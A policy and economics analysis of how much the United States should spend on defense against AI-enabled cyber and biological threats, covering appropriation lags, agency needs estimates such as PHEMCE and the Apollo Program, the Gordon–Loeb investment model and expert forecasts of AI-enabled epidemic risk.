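If attackers could use a comparable open model after a lag of seven months, new cyber staff would arrive 15 months after that, even with the fastest ordinary budget (10 months) and a year of hiring. With the slowest budget and a four-month lag, they would arrive 37 months after the lag ended. Grants under the fastest budget would be half spent 32 months after the lag ended.

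If a forecast leads an agency to request money earlier, the exposure shortens by the same number of months. To have the staff ready in the first example, CISA would have to request the money 15 months before a leading model showed the capability. This is difficult but not absurd, because the general trend in cyber ability has been visible for more than 15 months. An agency can know that water utilities will need help without predicting the exact model.

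The calculation is less useful for vaccines, because nobody can design a vaccine against a particular engineered virus before identifying it. Governments can instead use the buffer to prepare manufacturing methods, trial networks and broad-spectrum drugs. None of the lags in the table is specific to biology.

Late funding still helps, since the threat continues after the lag ends and attackers don't all act on the first day. Agencies can also respond without new appropriations, as CISA did when it ordered faster repairs in June 2026. But if a new program starts its funding request when a capability appears, defenders will usually be exposed for a year or more. Emergency funding is faster, but Congress used it in 2001 and 2020 only after people had started dying.

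### Keeping money and capacity ready

A reserve fund lets an agency spend before Congress passes an emergency law. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had one in early 2020, and the health department made up to $105 million available from it before Congress acted. The 2021 infrastructure law that created the state cyber grants also set up a response fund with $20 million a year. That fund opens when the homeland security secretary declares that a significant incident is under way or imminent. Such a fund could help more if it could also open after a measured jump in attackers' abilities.

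Idle reserves cost less than they seem to, because the Treasury doesn't need to borrow the money until an agency spends it. The political drawbacks are larger. The full sum counts against spending limits in the year Congress approves it, which leaves less for other programs, and later lawmakers may take back money that appears unused. Congress also gives up some control over how an agency spends the money. A narrow purpose and quick reporting to Congress would limit misuse, though a very narrow purpose could exclude the threat that arrives.

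Multi-year funding addresses the delay caused by annual budgeting. BioShield's ten-year fund assured companies that they would have a buyer and protected purchases from yearly budget fights, but it also tied a large sum to the threats officials feared in 2004. Congress later moved a substantial part of the fund to other health work, including BARDA's research, which made the money more flexible but weakened the assurance to companies.

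Advance purchase commitments are cheap if a product fails, but a company has to expect enough profit to take the risk. Suppose development costs $200 million and has a 30% chance of success. To break even on average, the company needs a payment on success of at least:

$$\frac{\$200\text{ million}}{0.3} \approx \$667\text{ million}$$

If the government pays half the development cost up front, the payment needed on success falls to about $333 million. The government's average cost is $200 million either way, before manufacturing costs and profit. Paying up front greatly reduces the company's risk, but the government loses $100 million if the product fails. Pfizer could carry the full risk in 2020, but VaxGen was poorly suited to do so. A mix of milestone payments and guaranteed orders therefore seems better for small companies, even though some of the money will pay for failures.

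Factories built in advance remove the wait for construction, but they cost money even when there is no emergency. In 2012, the health department agreed to pay about $440 million toward three centers that would develop countermeasures and make vaccines quickly in a crisis. Emergent BioSolutions, one of the companies it funded, contaminated COVID-19 vaccine doses at its Baltimore plant in 2021. Congressional investigators later found that nearly 400 million doses were wasted because of the company's quality problems. The plant had little experience producing at that scale. Keeping a factory ready therefore means paying for inspections and regular production, perhaps of ordinary vaccines, between emergencies.

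Cyber defense can use a cheaper kind of standing capacity. A government can pay security companies and software maintainers to be available at short notice, as the European Union does with its €36 million reserve. It can also keep an existing grant program running at a modest level. American states already have the planning committees and written plans that took a long time to set up after 2021, so renewed grants could probably move faster than the first ones did. That advantage will shrink if the people who ran the program leave while it is unfunded.

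## Needs estimates: what agencies and commissions say defense would cost

American health agencies estimate that they need $53.5 billion for medical countermeasures in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, but would have only $20 billion if funding stayed flat. Their estimate covers only part of biodefense and doesn't separate out the cost of defending against AI-enabled attacks. Some agencies and sectors have estimates for cyber defense, but nobody seems to have published one for the whole country.

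### Where the $33.5 billion gap comes from

The $53.5 billion comes from a professional judgment estimate, in which agencies say what their work would cost without weighing it against other uses of the money. In July 2026 the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) put the five-year need of the PHEMCE health agencies at $66.9 billion, $33.5 billion more than flat funding would provide. The whole gap falls in the last three years, because for the first two ASPR used the money Congress provided for 2025 and the President's request for 2026.

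| Billions of dollars, FY2027–2029 | Estimated need | Flat funding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 33.2 | 5.3 | 27.9 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 6.5 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| CDC | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| NIH | 10.8 | 10.5 | 0.3 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Together | 53.5 | 20.0 | 33.5 |

BARDA accounts for 83% of the gap and NIH for less than 1%, but this is weak evidence that BARDA has the greatest need, because each agency chose its own method. BARDA estimated the cost of meeting its goals, such as having countermeasures for every agent that the Department of Homeland Security has formally found to threaten national security. NIH mostly adjusted its existing research budget for inflation. BARDA's method will nearly always produce a larger gap than NIH's.

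NIH's gap also looks small because the 2026 figure it starts from includes $1.695 billion for a pandemic preparedness program that had no money in 2025. Without that program, NIH's countermeasure research would have fallen from $2.85 billion to $1.8 billion, or by 37%. The program helps explain the odd increase for NIH in the President's request. ASPR also warns that the NIH figures overstate the relevant work because they use a research category that predates a change in the agency's priorities.

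The gap is somewhat smaller when measured from what Congress actually provided. BARDA's programs and the stockpile received an extra $675 million for 2026, and providing that extra amount every year for three years would reduce the gap by about $2 billion.

### Whether BARDA could spend $13.7 billion in a year

BARDA's estimated need jumps from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. Two lines account for 78% of the increase.

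| BARDA, millions of dollars | FY2026 request | FY2027 need | FY2028 need | FY2029 need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-agnostic countermeasures | 43 | 4,861 | 1,048 | 2,867 |
| Pandemic influenza | 300 | 4,810 | 4,148 | 4,381 |
| Management and administration | 218 | 708 | 708 | 708 |
| Everything else | 1,222 | 3,356 | 2,610 | 3,008 |
| Total | 1,783 | 13,735 | 8,514 | 10,964 |

A threat-agnostic countermeasure works against many threats instead of one named disease. Examples include a drug that treats lung failure whatever the cause, a test that reads all the genetic material in a sample, and a vaccine factory that can switch quickly to a new virus. BARDA also wants to run these factories every year to test them and add to the stockpile.

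The influenza money would support an official goal of having finished vaccine within 12 weeks after an influenza pandemic is declared. BARDA would spend about $1.8 billion on better vaccines in 2027 and $1.5 billion on production facilities.

The best evidence that BARDA could handle such sums is Operation Warp Speed's $18 billion, but that program responded to an emergency and had vaccine designs that were almost ready. ASPR says that broad-spectrum antivirals and drugs that treat a syndrome whatever its cause, both of which BARDA wants, are "under-represented in the pipeline". BARDA mainly funds late development, so it can't spend much on these products until earlier research produces them. Yet the estimate multiplies BARDA's budget almost eightfold while raising NIH's by about 1%.

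Staffing could be another problem. In the 2026 request, BARDA had $1 for management and administration for every $8 in its budget, while in the 2027 estimate it would have $1 for every $19. Large contracts need less paperwork per dollar than small ones, but somebody still has to judge whether a company can deliver, as the VaxGen failure showed.

Manufacturers can also lack capacity. ASPR admits that its earlier estimates for some products did not match past appropriations or existing manufacturing levels, and it has lowered them for one anthrax vaccine, one smallpox vaccine and two Ebola treatments.

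BARDA could spread a large appropriation over several years of contracts, because almost all of the influenza funding is "no-year" money, which stays available until the agency uses it. Drug companies would have more reason to start early research if they knew the money was there. BARDA could probably commit much of $13.7 billion within a year, but a budget that grew over several years, with more for NIH at the start, would be easier to spend well.

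Funding for the plan's first year, fiscal year 2027, is already falling short of the estimate. ASPR released the estimate on 15 July 2026, less than three months before the year began, and a stopgap is now funding the agencies at roughly their 2026 level. Fiscal year 2027 accounts for about $13.6 billion of the $33.5 billion gap. The House committee's bill would give BARDA's group of programs $2.25 billion, a sixth of the estimated need.

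For 2027, the Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry group, requested $4.4 billion for BARDA's programs and the stockpile, much less than ASPR's estimate of $15.8 billion. Its members would have received much of the difference, so the group probably asked for what it thought Congress might grant. Members may also have doubted that they could use the larger sum so soon.

### What the estimate leaves out

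The $66.9 billion leaves out military programs, emergency appropriations, and most of the cost of delivering medicines to patients. The stockpile's share would not pay for everything on the government's own list of requirements. About half of the stockpile's 2027 increase would go to restocking products that BioShield used to buy.

The total still includes a lot that has little to do with attacks. Pandemic influenza accounts for $15.7 billion over the five years, more than any other single threat. Anthrax, smallpox, Ebola and the other agents in the main biological threat category together account for $7.3 billion, and chemical and radiological countermeasures for $3.6 billion.

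ASPR mentions AI only as a tool, for example to speed up drug development. About a third of the plan's total, $22.5 billion, is for threat-agnostic work, which could help against an unfamiliar virus, including one designed with AI. But that sum isn't based on an estimate of how AI changes the danger, so it doesn't account for a faster spread of dangerous capabilities.

Prashant Yadav, who studies medical supply chains at the Council on Foreign Relations, criticized the document for lacking a cohesive action plan. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to* reports his view that scattered responsibility and poor coordination keep the government from setting clear priorities. He thinks this will matter most if Congress provides only part of the money, which "will require making some tough choices".

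Yadav's criticism seems fair, even though a professional judgment estimate ignores competing priorities by design. The law behind this estimate also requires a plan that helps set priorities and includes measurable outputs. ASPR names respiratory diseases and drug-resistant infections as the highest priorities, but it describes most of the work in phrases such as "continue to support", which give Congress little help in deciding what to buy with, say, a tenth of the missing money.

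ASPR's covering letter says that the document doesn't replace the President's request, so Congress has not formally received a request for the $53.5 billion, although CIDRAP calls the document a proposed budget. ASPR's table shows an increase of about 90% for CDC, not the 388% that CIDRAP reports.

### The Apollo Program and the 2021 White House plan

*The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021), a report by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, gives the best-known American estimate of biodefense costs from outside the agencies, about $10 billion a year. The report drew on more than 125 experts and proposed a program to end the era of pandemic threats by 2030. The commission compared the program's cost with that of COVID-19 to the United States, which it estimated at more than $16 trillion. Ten years of the program would cost about 0.6% of that.

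The program covers fifteen technology priorities. One is to develop a vaccine against at least one virus in each of the 25 viral families known to infect people, so that scientists already have a method to adapt when a related virus appears. Others include home tests, better protective equipment, and ways to stop pathogens spreading indoors. Masks and clean air can protect people before anyone has identified the pathogen, so they are especially useful against an engineered one. ASPR's estimate includes far less of this kind of protection. It would give the federal institute that tests respirators $134 million over five years, or 0.2% of the total.

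The $10 billion figure is now out of date. Four fiscal years remain until the end of 2030, so if the full $100 billion of work remained, finishing on time would take $25 billion a year. The real figure would be lower because agencies have done some of the work, but they have also abandoned some of it, including BARDA's mRNA vaccine projects.

In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior officials, made AI the sixteenth priority of its Apollo Program for Biodefense, the first addition since the program began. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in disease surveillance, countermeasure design, tracing a pathogen's origin, marking AI-generated genetic sequences, testing AI models before release, and better screening of DNA orders. It gives no cost estimate for any of these.

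The reasons for the addition vary in strength. The commission cites 2025 research in which AI tools redesigned dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs missed the genetic sequences. Better screening could address this specific weakness. The commission also cites trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote much better plans for obtaining biological weapons when they had a leading AI model. But a better plan is still far from a working pathogen, and the 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices.

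The White House proposed a program of similar size eight months after the original Apollo report. *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) called for $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, according to NTD's *Biden Admin Releases $65 Billion Plan to Handle Future Pandemics*, or $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year. The administration wanted at least $15 billion of that immediately (ASCP's *Biden Administration Seeking $65B For Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2021)). It later asked for the $88.2 billion package that Congress never funded.

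Most of the $65.3 billion was for threats of any origin. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Biden Administration Outlines $65.3-Bn Pandemic Preparedness Plan* lists $3.1 billion for protective equipment and $2 billion for biosafety, biosecurity and deterrence. That $2 billion, 3% of the plan, is the part most clearly about preventing accidents and attacks.

The White House's $65.3 billion and ASPR's $66.9 billion are almost the same by coincidence. ASPR's total covers five years and includes money the agencies already receive. The White House requested new investment over a longer period, including for work outside the health agencies.

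### International and biotechnology estimates

In 2021 a panel set up by the G20, a group of large economies, called for at least $75 billion in extra international funding for pandemic preparedness over five years, or $15 billion a year. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that preparedness worldwide would cost $31.1 billion a year, of which at least $10.5 billion would have to be new international money. The Pandemic Fund, which came out of this work, awarded an average of about $440 million a year in its first two rounds, roughly 4% of the $10.5 billion.

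These figures cover natural outbreaks as much as attacks, and much of the money would go toward building basic laboratories and disease tracking in poorer countries. Richer countries would benefit too, because an attacker could release a pathogen anywhere.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, recommended in 2025 that the United States spend at least $15 billion on biotechnology over five years. Its main concern was competition with China. Some of the money could help biodefense, for instance by expanding American drug manufacturing, but the full $3 billion a year is not a biodefense need.

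Other recent work takes AI more seriously but does not give a comparable total. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), treats AI-enabled biological threats as a central problem. It recommends that the country deter attacks by becoming so good at detecting, tracing and recovering from them that an adversary would expect to gain little. It also proposes a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund, with multiyear funding, matching grants for states, and emergency funding that starts automatically.

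### The price of testing AI models

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated the cost of one item on the biodefense commission's AI list. It says CAISI, the government center that tests advanced AI models, would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned to it. IFP puts CAISI's current budget at about $15 million a year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

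The researchers reached the $84 million estimate by listing CAISI's tasks, estimating how many people each would need, and checking the result with members of AI testing organizations. They assumed each technical employee would cost about $350,000, including overhead. The estimate includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for running tests and watching the industry, $10.2 million for sharing results and working with companies and other countries, and $3.5 million for outside expertise. The remaining $32 million covers computing, contractors, management and support staff.

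The researchers set the allowance for computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or just under $6 million a year, which looks low. A center that has to run many tests on every important model, each as long as AISI's simulated attacks, could easily need more.

IFP also estimated that a limited version of CAISI, able to run basic tests and do little else, would cost $26 million a year. The President requested $27 million for 2027, which would almost double the center's budget but close only about a sixth of the gap between $15 million and $84 million. The administration prepared the request before the April 2026 jump in cyber ability.

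This is the only estimate here for responding specifically to AI-enabled threats, and it covers measuring those threats, not stopping them. Measurement is still cheap if it gives every other program earlier warning. But the results have to reach the agencies that need them, and according to IFP, CISA went weeks without access to Mythos Preview after its release.

### Partial estimates for cyber defense

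The closest thing to an official estimate of CISA's needs is the homeland security secretary's figure of about 600 more employees. At $200,000 to $350,000 each, including overhead, they would cost $120 million to $210 million a year, or 5% to 8% of CISA's budget. The $350,000 is the Institute for Progress's figure for highly paid AI specialists, so the actual cost is probably closer to the low end of the range.

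The 600 figure mostly covers replacements for people who left, so it is a poor measure of what CISA would need to protect the country. The administration's view of the right size has also changed quickly. According to IBTimes UK, its 2026 budget proposed cutting CISA to 2,649 positions. The 2027 budget proposed 2,865. Congress still has to fund a specific number of positions, although Nick Andersen, the acting director, has sensibly said he cares more about having the right people in the right roles than about reaching a particular headcount.

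In 2022, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a ten-part plan to secure open-source software, estimated to cost about $150 million over two years. It included security training, audits of important programs and faster fixes. The plan predates the surge in AI-generated vulnerability reports, so a current version would probably need much more money to pay people to check reports and write fixes.

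Health care has the largest estimate. In January 2025 the health department proposed stricter security rules for hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors, and estimated that complying would cost them about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. The organizations would pay most of that and eventually pass it on to patients and into insurance premiums. The direct public help the department proposed in 2024 would have been much smaller: $800 million to improve security at about 2,000 hospitals with few resources (about $400,000 each), and $500 million in incentives for hospitals to adopt stronger protections.

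A national total could grow quickly. For example, the United States has roughly 10,000 community water systems that each serve more than 3,300 people. Giving each system one break-in test, at CISA's average cost of $80,000, would cost about $800 million. Repairing the weaknesses found would cost extra. CISA proposes to give up 240 tests a year, and at that rate, testing every system once would take more than 40 years. Many small utilities could get most of the benefit from cheaper steps such as changing default passwords and taking pump controls off the public internet.

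A full national estimate would also need a standard for how secure each system should be. Health officials can count the doses needed for a given number of people, but there is no obvious equivalent for a power company, and security that was adequate in March 2026 may have been inadequate by April. Someone would then have to divide the cost between taxpayers and the private companies that own much of the infrastructure. Without a total, Congress has a harder time judging whether CISA's $2.6 billion is far too little or roughly right.

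### The estimates in dollars per year

These estimates overlap, so adding them up would count some work more than once. For example, vaccines for whole viral families appear both in the Apollo Program and in NIH's part of the PHEMCE estimate. Some rows include current spending, and others show only new money.

| Estimate | What it covers | Dollars a year | Price for AI-enabled threats |
|---|---|---|---|
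| PHEMCE agencies, FY2027–2029 | US countermeasures, including current funding | $17.8 billion ($11.2 billion above flat funding) | No |
| Apollo Program, 2021 | US biodefense technology | about $10 billion | No; the 2026 addition has no price |
| White House plan, 2021 | US pandemic preparedness | $6.5–9.3 billion | No |
| G20 panel, 2021 | Extra international funding | $15 billion | No |
| World Health Organization and World Bank, 2022 | Preparedness worldwide | $31.1 billion ($10.5 billion in new international money) | No |
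| Emerging biotechnology commission, 2025 | US biotechnology, mostly for other purposes | $3 billion | No |
| IFP, 2026 | A fully equipped CAISI | $84 million | Yes, for testing models |
| 600 more CISA staff (illustration) | Salaries and overhead | $120–210 million | No |
| Open-source plan, 2022 | Software security | $75 million | No |
| Health department rules, 2025 | Cybersecurity in health care, mostly private money | $9 billion, then $6 billion | No |
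| State and local groups' request, 2026 | Cyber grants for one year | $300 million | No |

The three broad American biodefense estimates range from $6.5 billion to $17.8 billion a year. The highest includes the $6.7 billion that health agencies already receive, so the estimates are closer than they look. All three would be large increases for biodefense, but even the highest equals about nine days of capital spending by the four largest AI investors.

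### Who would receive the money

Drug companies and their suppliers would receive much of the PHEMCE money. BARDA and the stockpile account for two-thirds of the $66.9 billion, and they mostly pay companies to develop, make and store products. NIH would receive a quarter, largely for scientists at universities, companies and its own laboratories. CDC and the Food and Drug Administration would share the remaining 7%, mainly for staff and laboratories.

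Most of the estimates come from people with a stake in the result. The PHEMCE agencies estimated the cost of their own work, and an agency rarely gains by reporting that it needs less. The biodefense commission doesn't spend federal money, but it wants government biodefense researchers to have secure access to the most advanced AI models, which would create customers for AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft took part in the public meeting that preceded the commission's decision, according to HSToday's *Biodefense Commission Adds AI as New Technology Priority in Preparedness Effort*. The companies had relevant expertise but also a commercial interest in the outcome.

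The estimates could still be right despite these interests. People who know what vaccine factories cost usually work for the companies that build them or the agencies that fund them. An independent reviewer such as the Government Accountability Office could check the largest assumptions at little cost, starting with BARDA's $4.9 billion for threat-agnostic countermeasures in 2027. Congress could also ask ASPR what it would buy first with an extra $1 billion, $5 billion or $10 billion, which would address much of Yadav's criticism.

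## Economic models: how much defense is worth buying

Building vaccine factories before the next pandemic would probably return several dollars for every dollar spent. For defense against AI-enabled epidemics, the best yearly budget ranges from nothing to about $10 billion, depending on which plausible inputs are used. The range is wide because forecasters disagree about how likely and how deadly such an epidemic would be, and because nobody has measured how much protection a dollar buys.

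### Why spending should not simply follow risk

One possible rule is to spend on each danger in proportion to its size. In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee applies this rule to alignment, the research on making AI systems do what people intend. Lee compares a US military budget of about $800 billion with about $0.1 billion for AI safety, and concludes that policymakers who accept both budgets must believe AI is 8,000 times less dangerous than military threats. By Lee's calculation, they would have to put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at about 0.001%. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate forecasts) puts it at 2.1%, and the median AI expert at 5% to 12%.

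The same argument could be made for biodefense or cyber defense, and it would have the same flaw. The size of a threat doesn't determine how much loss additional spending would prevent. Suppose one threat causes expected losses of $10 billion a year, but existing programs already do nearly everything useful, so another dollar prevents only 50 cents of loss. A second threat causes expected losses of $1 billion a year, and another dollar spent on it prevents $5 of loss. The next dollar should go to the second threat, even though the first is ten times as large.

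Lee recognizes this in a footnote, which assumes that the same percentage increase in spending would reduce both risks by a similar percentage. The proportional rule does follow from that assumption. If spending *x* on a threat leaves an expected loss of *R*, and 1% more spending cuts that loss by *k*%, the last dollar prevents *kR/x* dollars of loss. A fixed budget does the most good when the last dollar prevents the same loss on both threats, which gives:

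$$\frac{x_1}{x_2} = \frac{k_1 R_1}{k_2 R_2}$$

Spending is proportional to the remaining risk only if *k* is the same for both. Commenters on the letter doubted that it is. One said that armies know what to buy, while nobody has a concrete plan for buying AI safety. Another argued that military spending also rewards politicians' constituents, so the military budget is a poor measure of what reducing a risk is worth.

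Lee replied that spending with a 50% chance of working still has half the expected benefit. This is a good argument against spending almost nothing. If the two risks were equally large but *k* were 100 times smaller for AI, alignment would still get $8 billion under the formula, or 80 times the letter's figure. The complaint about low spending may therefore be right even though the rule is wrong. But the formula can't produce a budget without a value for *k*, and nobody knows that value for a new kind of defense.

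### How much security a firm should buy

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, work out the best budget for a single firm. Let *v* be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no security, *L* the loss if it does, and *z* the firm's extra spending. The spending lowers the probability of a breach to *S(z, v)*. (They also multiply *L* by the chance that an attack comes at all, which is 100% in the example here.) The firm's expected gain is the loss it prevents minus what it spends:

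$$[v - S(z,v)]\,L - z$$

Each extra dollar prevents less loss than the one before. The firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss:

$$-\frac{\partial S}{\partial z}\,L = 1$$

To get a number, the firm needs a formula for how spending reduces the risk. One of the simplest that Gordon and Loeb consider is *S = v/(az + 1)*, where *a* measures how productive the spending is. The condition then becomes:

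$$\frac{vaL}{(az+1)^2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad z^* = \frac{\sqrt{vaL}-1}{a}$$

Take a loss of $10 million and *a* = 0.000001 per dollar, so that the first $1 million halves the chance of a breach.

| Chance of a breach without new spending | Expected loss without it | Best spending | Share of expected loss | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1 million | 0 | 0% | $1 million |
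| 0.4 | $4 million | $1 million | 25% | $2 million |
| 0.6 | $6 million | $1.45 million | 24% | $2.45 million |
| 0.9 | $9 million | $2 million | 22% | $3 million |

In the last row, the firm stops spending while it still has a 30% chance of a breach. A third $1 million would lower that chance to 22.5% and prevent $750,000 of expected loss, which is $250,000 less than it would cost. It can therefore be sensible for a firm to accept a considerable risk of a breach.

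With this formula, the best spending is never more than 25% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb prove a more general limit for two broad families of formulas:

$$z^* < \frac{vL}{e} \approx 0.37\,vL$$

The first family raises *az + 1* to a power *β* of at least 1. The largest possible share is then [*β*/(*β* + 1)]<sup>*β*+1</sup>, which is 25% when *β* is 1 and approaches 1/*e* as *β* grows.

In the second family, *S = v<sup>az+1</sup>*, and very vulnerable systems are extremely expensive to protect. With the same loss and the same *a*, the best spending at *v* = 0.6 rises to about $2.2 million. At *v* = 0.9 it falls to zero, because the first dollar would prevent only 95 cents of loss. The two formulas therefore lead to opposite recommendations for the most exposed systems. The first better fits a water utility that can take its pump controls off the public internet in an afternoon, while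 the second may better fit one that would have to replace all its old equipment.

The 37% limit depends on the assumptions that the firm cares only about average losses, already has basic security, and can add to it in small steps without a large fixed cost, and that attackers don't change their methods in response. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for other formulas relating security spending to the probability of a breach, and later researchers found some for which the best spending approaches the whole expected loss. Models in which the attacker adapts can also give much higher budgets.

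Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. For a loss that large, people reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid the risk, so 37% is not a sound cap on CISA's or BARDA's budget.

### Losses that fall on other people

*Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) describes the loss *L* in this model as the loss to the firm. The calculation excludes harm to anyone else.

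Suppose a hospital would lose $10 million in a breach and its patients would lose another $30 million through delayed treatment and stolen records. With *v* = 0.6 and the first formula, the hospital does best for itself by spending $1.45 million on defense, which leaves a 24% chance of a breach. If the patients' losses are counted too, the best amount rises to $3.9 million, which lowers the chance to 12%.

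The extra $2.45 million would prevent $4.9 million in expected losses, but only about $1.2 million of that would be the hospital's own. The hospital would lose money by spending more, so good management alone won't close the gap. A grant could close it, and would prevent two dollars in expected losses for each dollar spent, provided the hospital didn't cut its own security budget in response. Requiring recipients to contribute some of their own money, as the state cyber grants do, reduces that risk but makes the grants harder for the poorest organizations to use. Regulation or liability for patients' losses could have a similar effect without public money, though a hospital with no spare cash might have to cut care to comply.

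### What vaccine capacity is worth before a pandemic

Vaccine makers face a similar problem when deciding whether to build factories they may never need. Glennerster, Che and colleagues argue in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* that manufacturers often have too little incentive to expand capacity or move quickly, and that governments can strengthen that incentive.

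Whether faster vaccination is worth paying for depends on how much pandemics cost and how much of that cost it would prevent. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) combines estimates of how often pandemics of each severity occur with the deaths, lost output and lost education they would cause. It estimates that pandemics will cost the world an average of more than $700 billion a year, with a present value of nearly $18 trillion. An earlier version, *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (2022), estimated $800 billion a year, including $130 billion for the European Union.

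Losses are far below the $700 billion annual average in most years and far above it in a few. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2022), a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, reports that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths, nearly $14 trillion in lost output and more than $10 trillion in lost future wages from disrupted schooling. The economic losses alone equal about 34 years of average losses.

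Glennerster and colleagues examine a program that spends $60 billion up front on vaccine production capacity and supplies, and $5 billion a year afterward. It would allow manufacturers to make enough vaccine for 70% of the world's population within six months of a new virus appearing. The researchers estimate a net gain of more than $500 billion compared with waiting for a pandemic before investing.

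The ratio of $700 billion to $18 trillion suggests that they discount future losses at about 4% a year. At that rate, the program costs $185 billion in today's money:

$$\$60\text{ billion} + \frac{\$5\text{ billion}}{0.04} = \$185\text{ billion}$$

Adding the net gain to the program's cost gives total benefits of at least $685 billion, or about $3.70 for each dollar spent. The program would be well worth its cost, but it would prevent only about 4% of the $18 trillion in expected losses.

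A program by the United States alone would bring a net gain of more than $60 billion, so the country has good reason to proceed without waiting for others. But the $3.70 figure is an average for one large program. The first factories probably bring a higher return than the last, so the average doesn't show that doubling the program would double its value.

The estimate also assumes that the capacity will work when needed, and the contaminated doses at Emergent's Baltimore plant show that it may not. The figure for how often pandemics occur is based on records going back to 1600. Glennerster and colleagues acknowledge that this frequency can change, for example because of antibiotics. The records also cover mostly natural outbreaks, so they can't capture any added risk from AI. Such a risk would make the capacity more valuable, as long as scientists could design a vaccine against an engineered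 virus.

### Expert forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Researchers have turned to surveys because there are so few past attacks to count. In the largest, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates under various assumptions about AI.

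| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same ability, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The 0.4% figure depends on several safeguards being in place together. Governments would require leading models to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals). Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A country that adopted only DNA screening should therefore expect a smaller reduction. The closed-weight requirement looks especially difficult now that the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

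Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them in April 2025. Later forecasts don't support the conclusion that the annual risk is now 1.5%.

Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the test, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median estimate of the risk of an epidemic for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question covered accidental releases as well as attacks and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Apparently, o3's result had not convinced them that an epidemic was much more likely. They may have doubted that good answers to written questions make someone capable in a laboratory.

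Before seeing the results of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, the median forecaster expected 27% of participants with AI to complete the three core tasks, but only about 5% did. After learning this, the forecasters lowered their median risk estimate to 0.2%. The virologists predicted the trial's results least accurately, with a median of 40% for the group with AI, while the superforecasters' median was 16%.

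Experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. These errors push the risk estimate in opposite directions, so it's unclear whether correcting both would raise or lower it. Forecasters also disagreed widely. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

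### From a probability to a budget

Suppose a defense program would lower the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, as in the expert study, and an epidemic would kill 100,000 people. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*. The yearly benefit is the change in probability times the damage:

$$(0.0125 - 0.004) \times 100{,}000 \times \$10\text{ million} = \$8.5\text{ billion}$$

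The value of the whole reduction in risk is the most that society should pay for it. The best budget is usually lower, because the last part of the reduction may cost more than it is worth.

To find that budget, we also need to know how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. No one has measured this. If the simple formula from the security model applied, and the first $1 billion a year halved the risk, the best budget would be:

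$$z^* = \left(\sqrt{\frac{\$12.5\text{ billion}}{\$1\text{ billion}}} - 1\right) \times \$1\text{ billion} \approx \$2.5\text{ billion}$$

The $12.5 billion is the expected yearly loss before any new spending, based on a 1.25% risk of losing $1 trillion. Spending $2.5 billion would lower that risk to 0.35%. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Expected loss a year before new spending | Best yearly budget |
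|---|---|---|
| None (1.25% risk, 100,000 deaths, first $1 billion halves the risk) | $12.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Risk of 0.3% | $3 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Risk of 0.005% | $50 million | 0 |
| One million deaths | $125 billion | $10.2 billion |
| Halving the risk takes $10 billion | $12.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Halving the risk takes $20 billion | $12.5 billion | 0 |
| Only American deaths count, at 4% of the total | $0.5 billion | 0 |

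Ten times as many deaths justify only about four times the budget, because each extra billion prevents fewer deaths than the one before. The result in the last row is another reason for countries to share the cost. It is based on deaths being proportional to population and leaves out economic losses, so it understates what the United States alone should spend.

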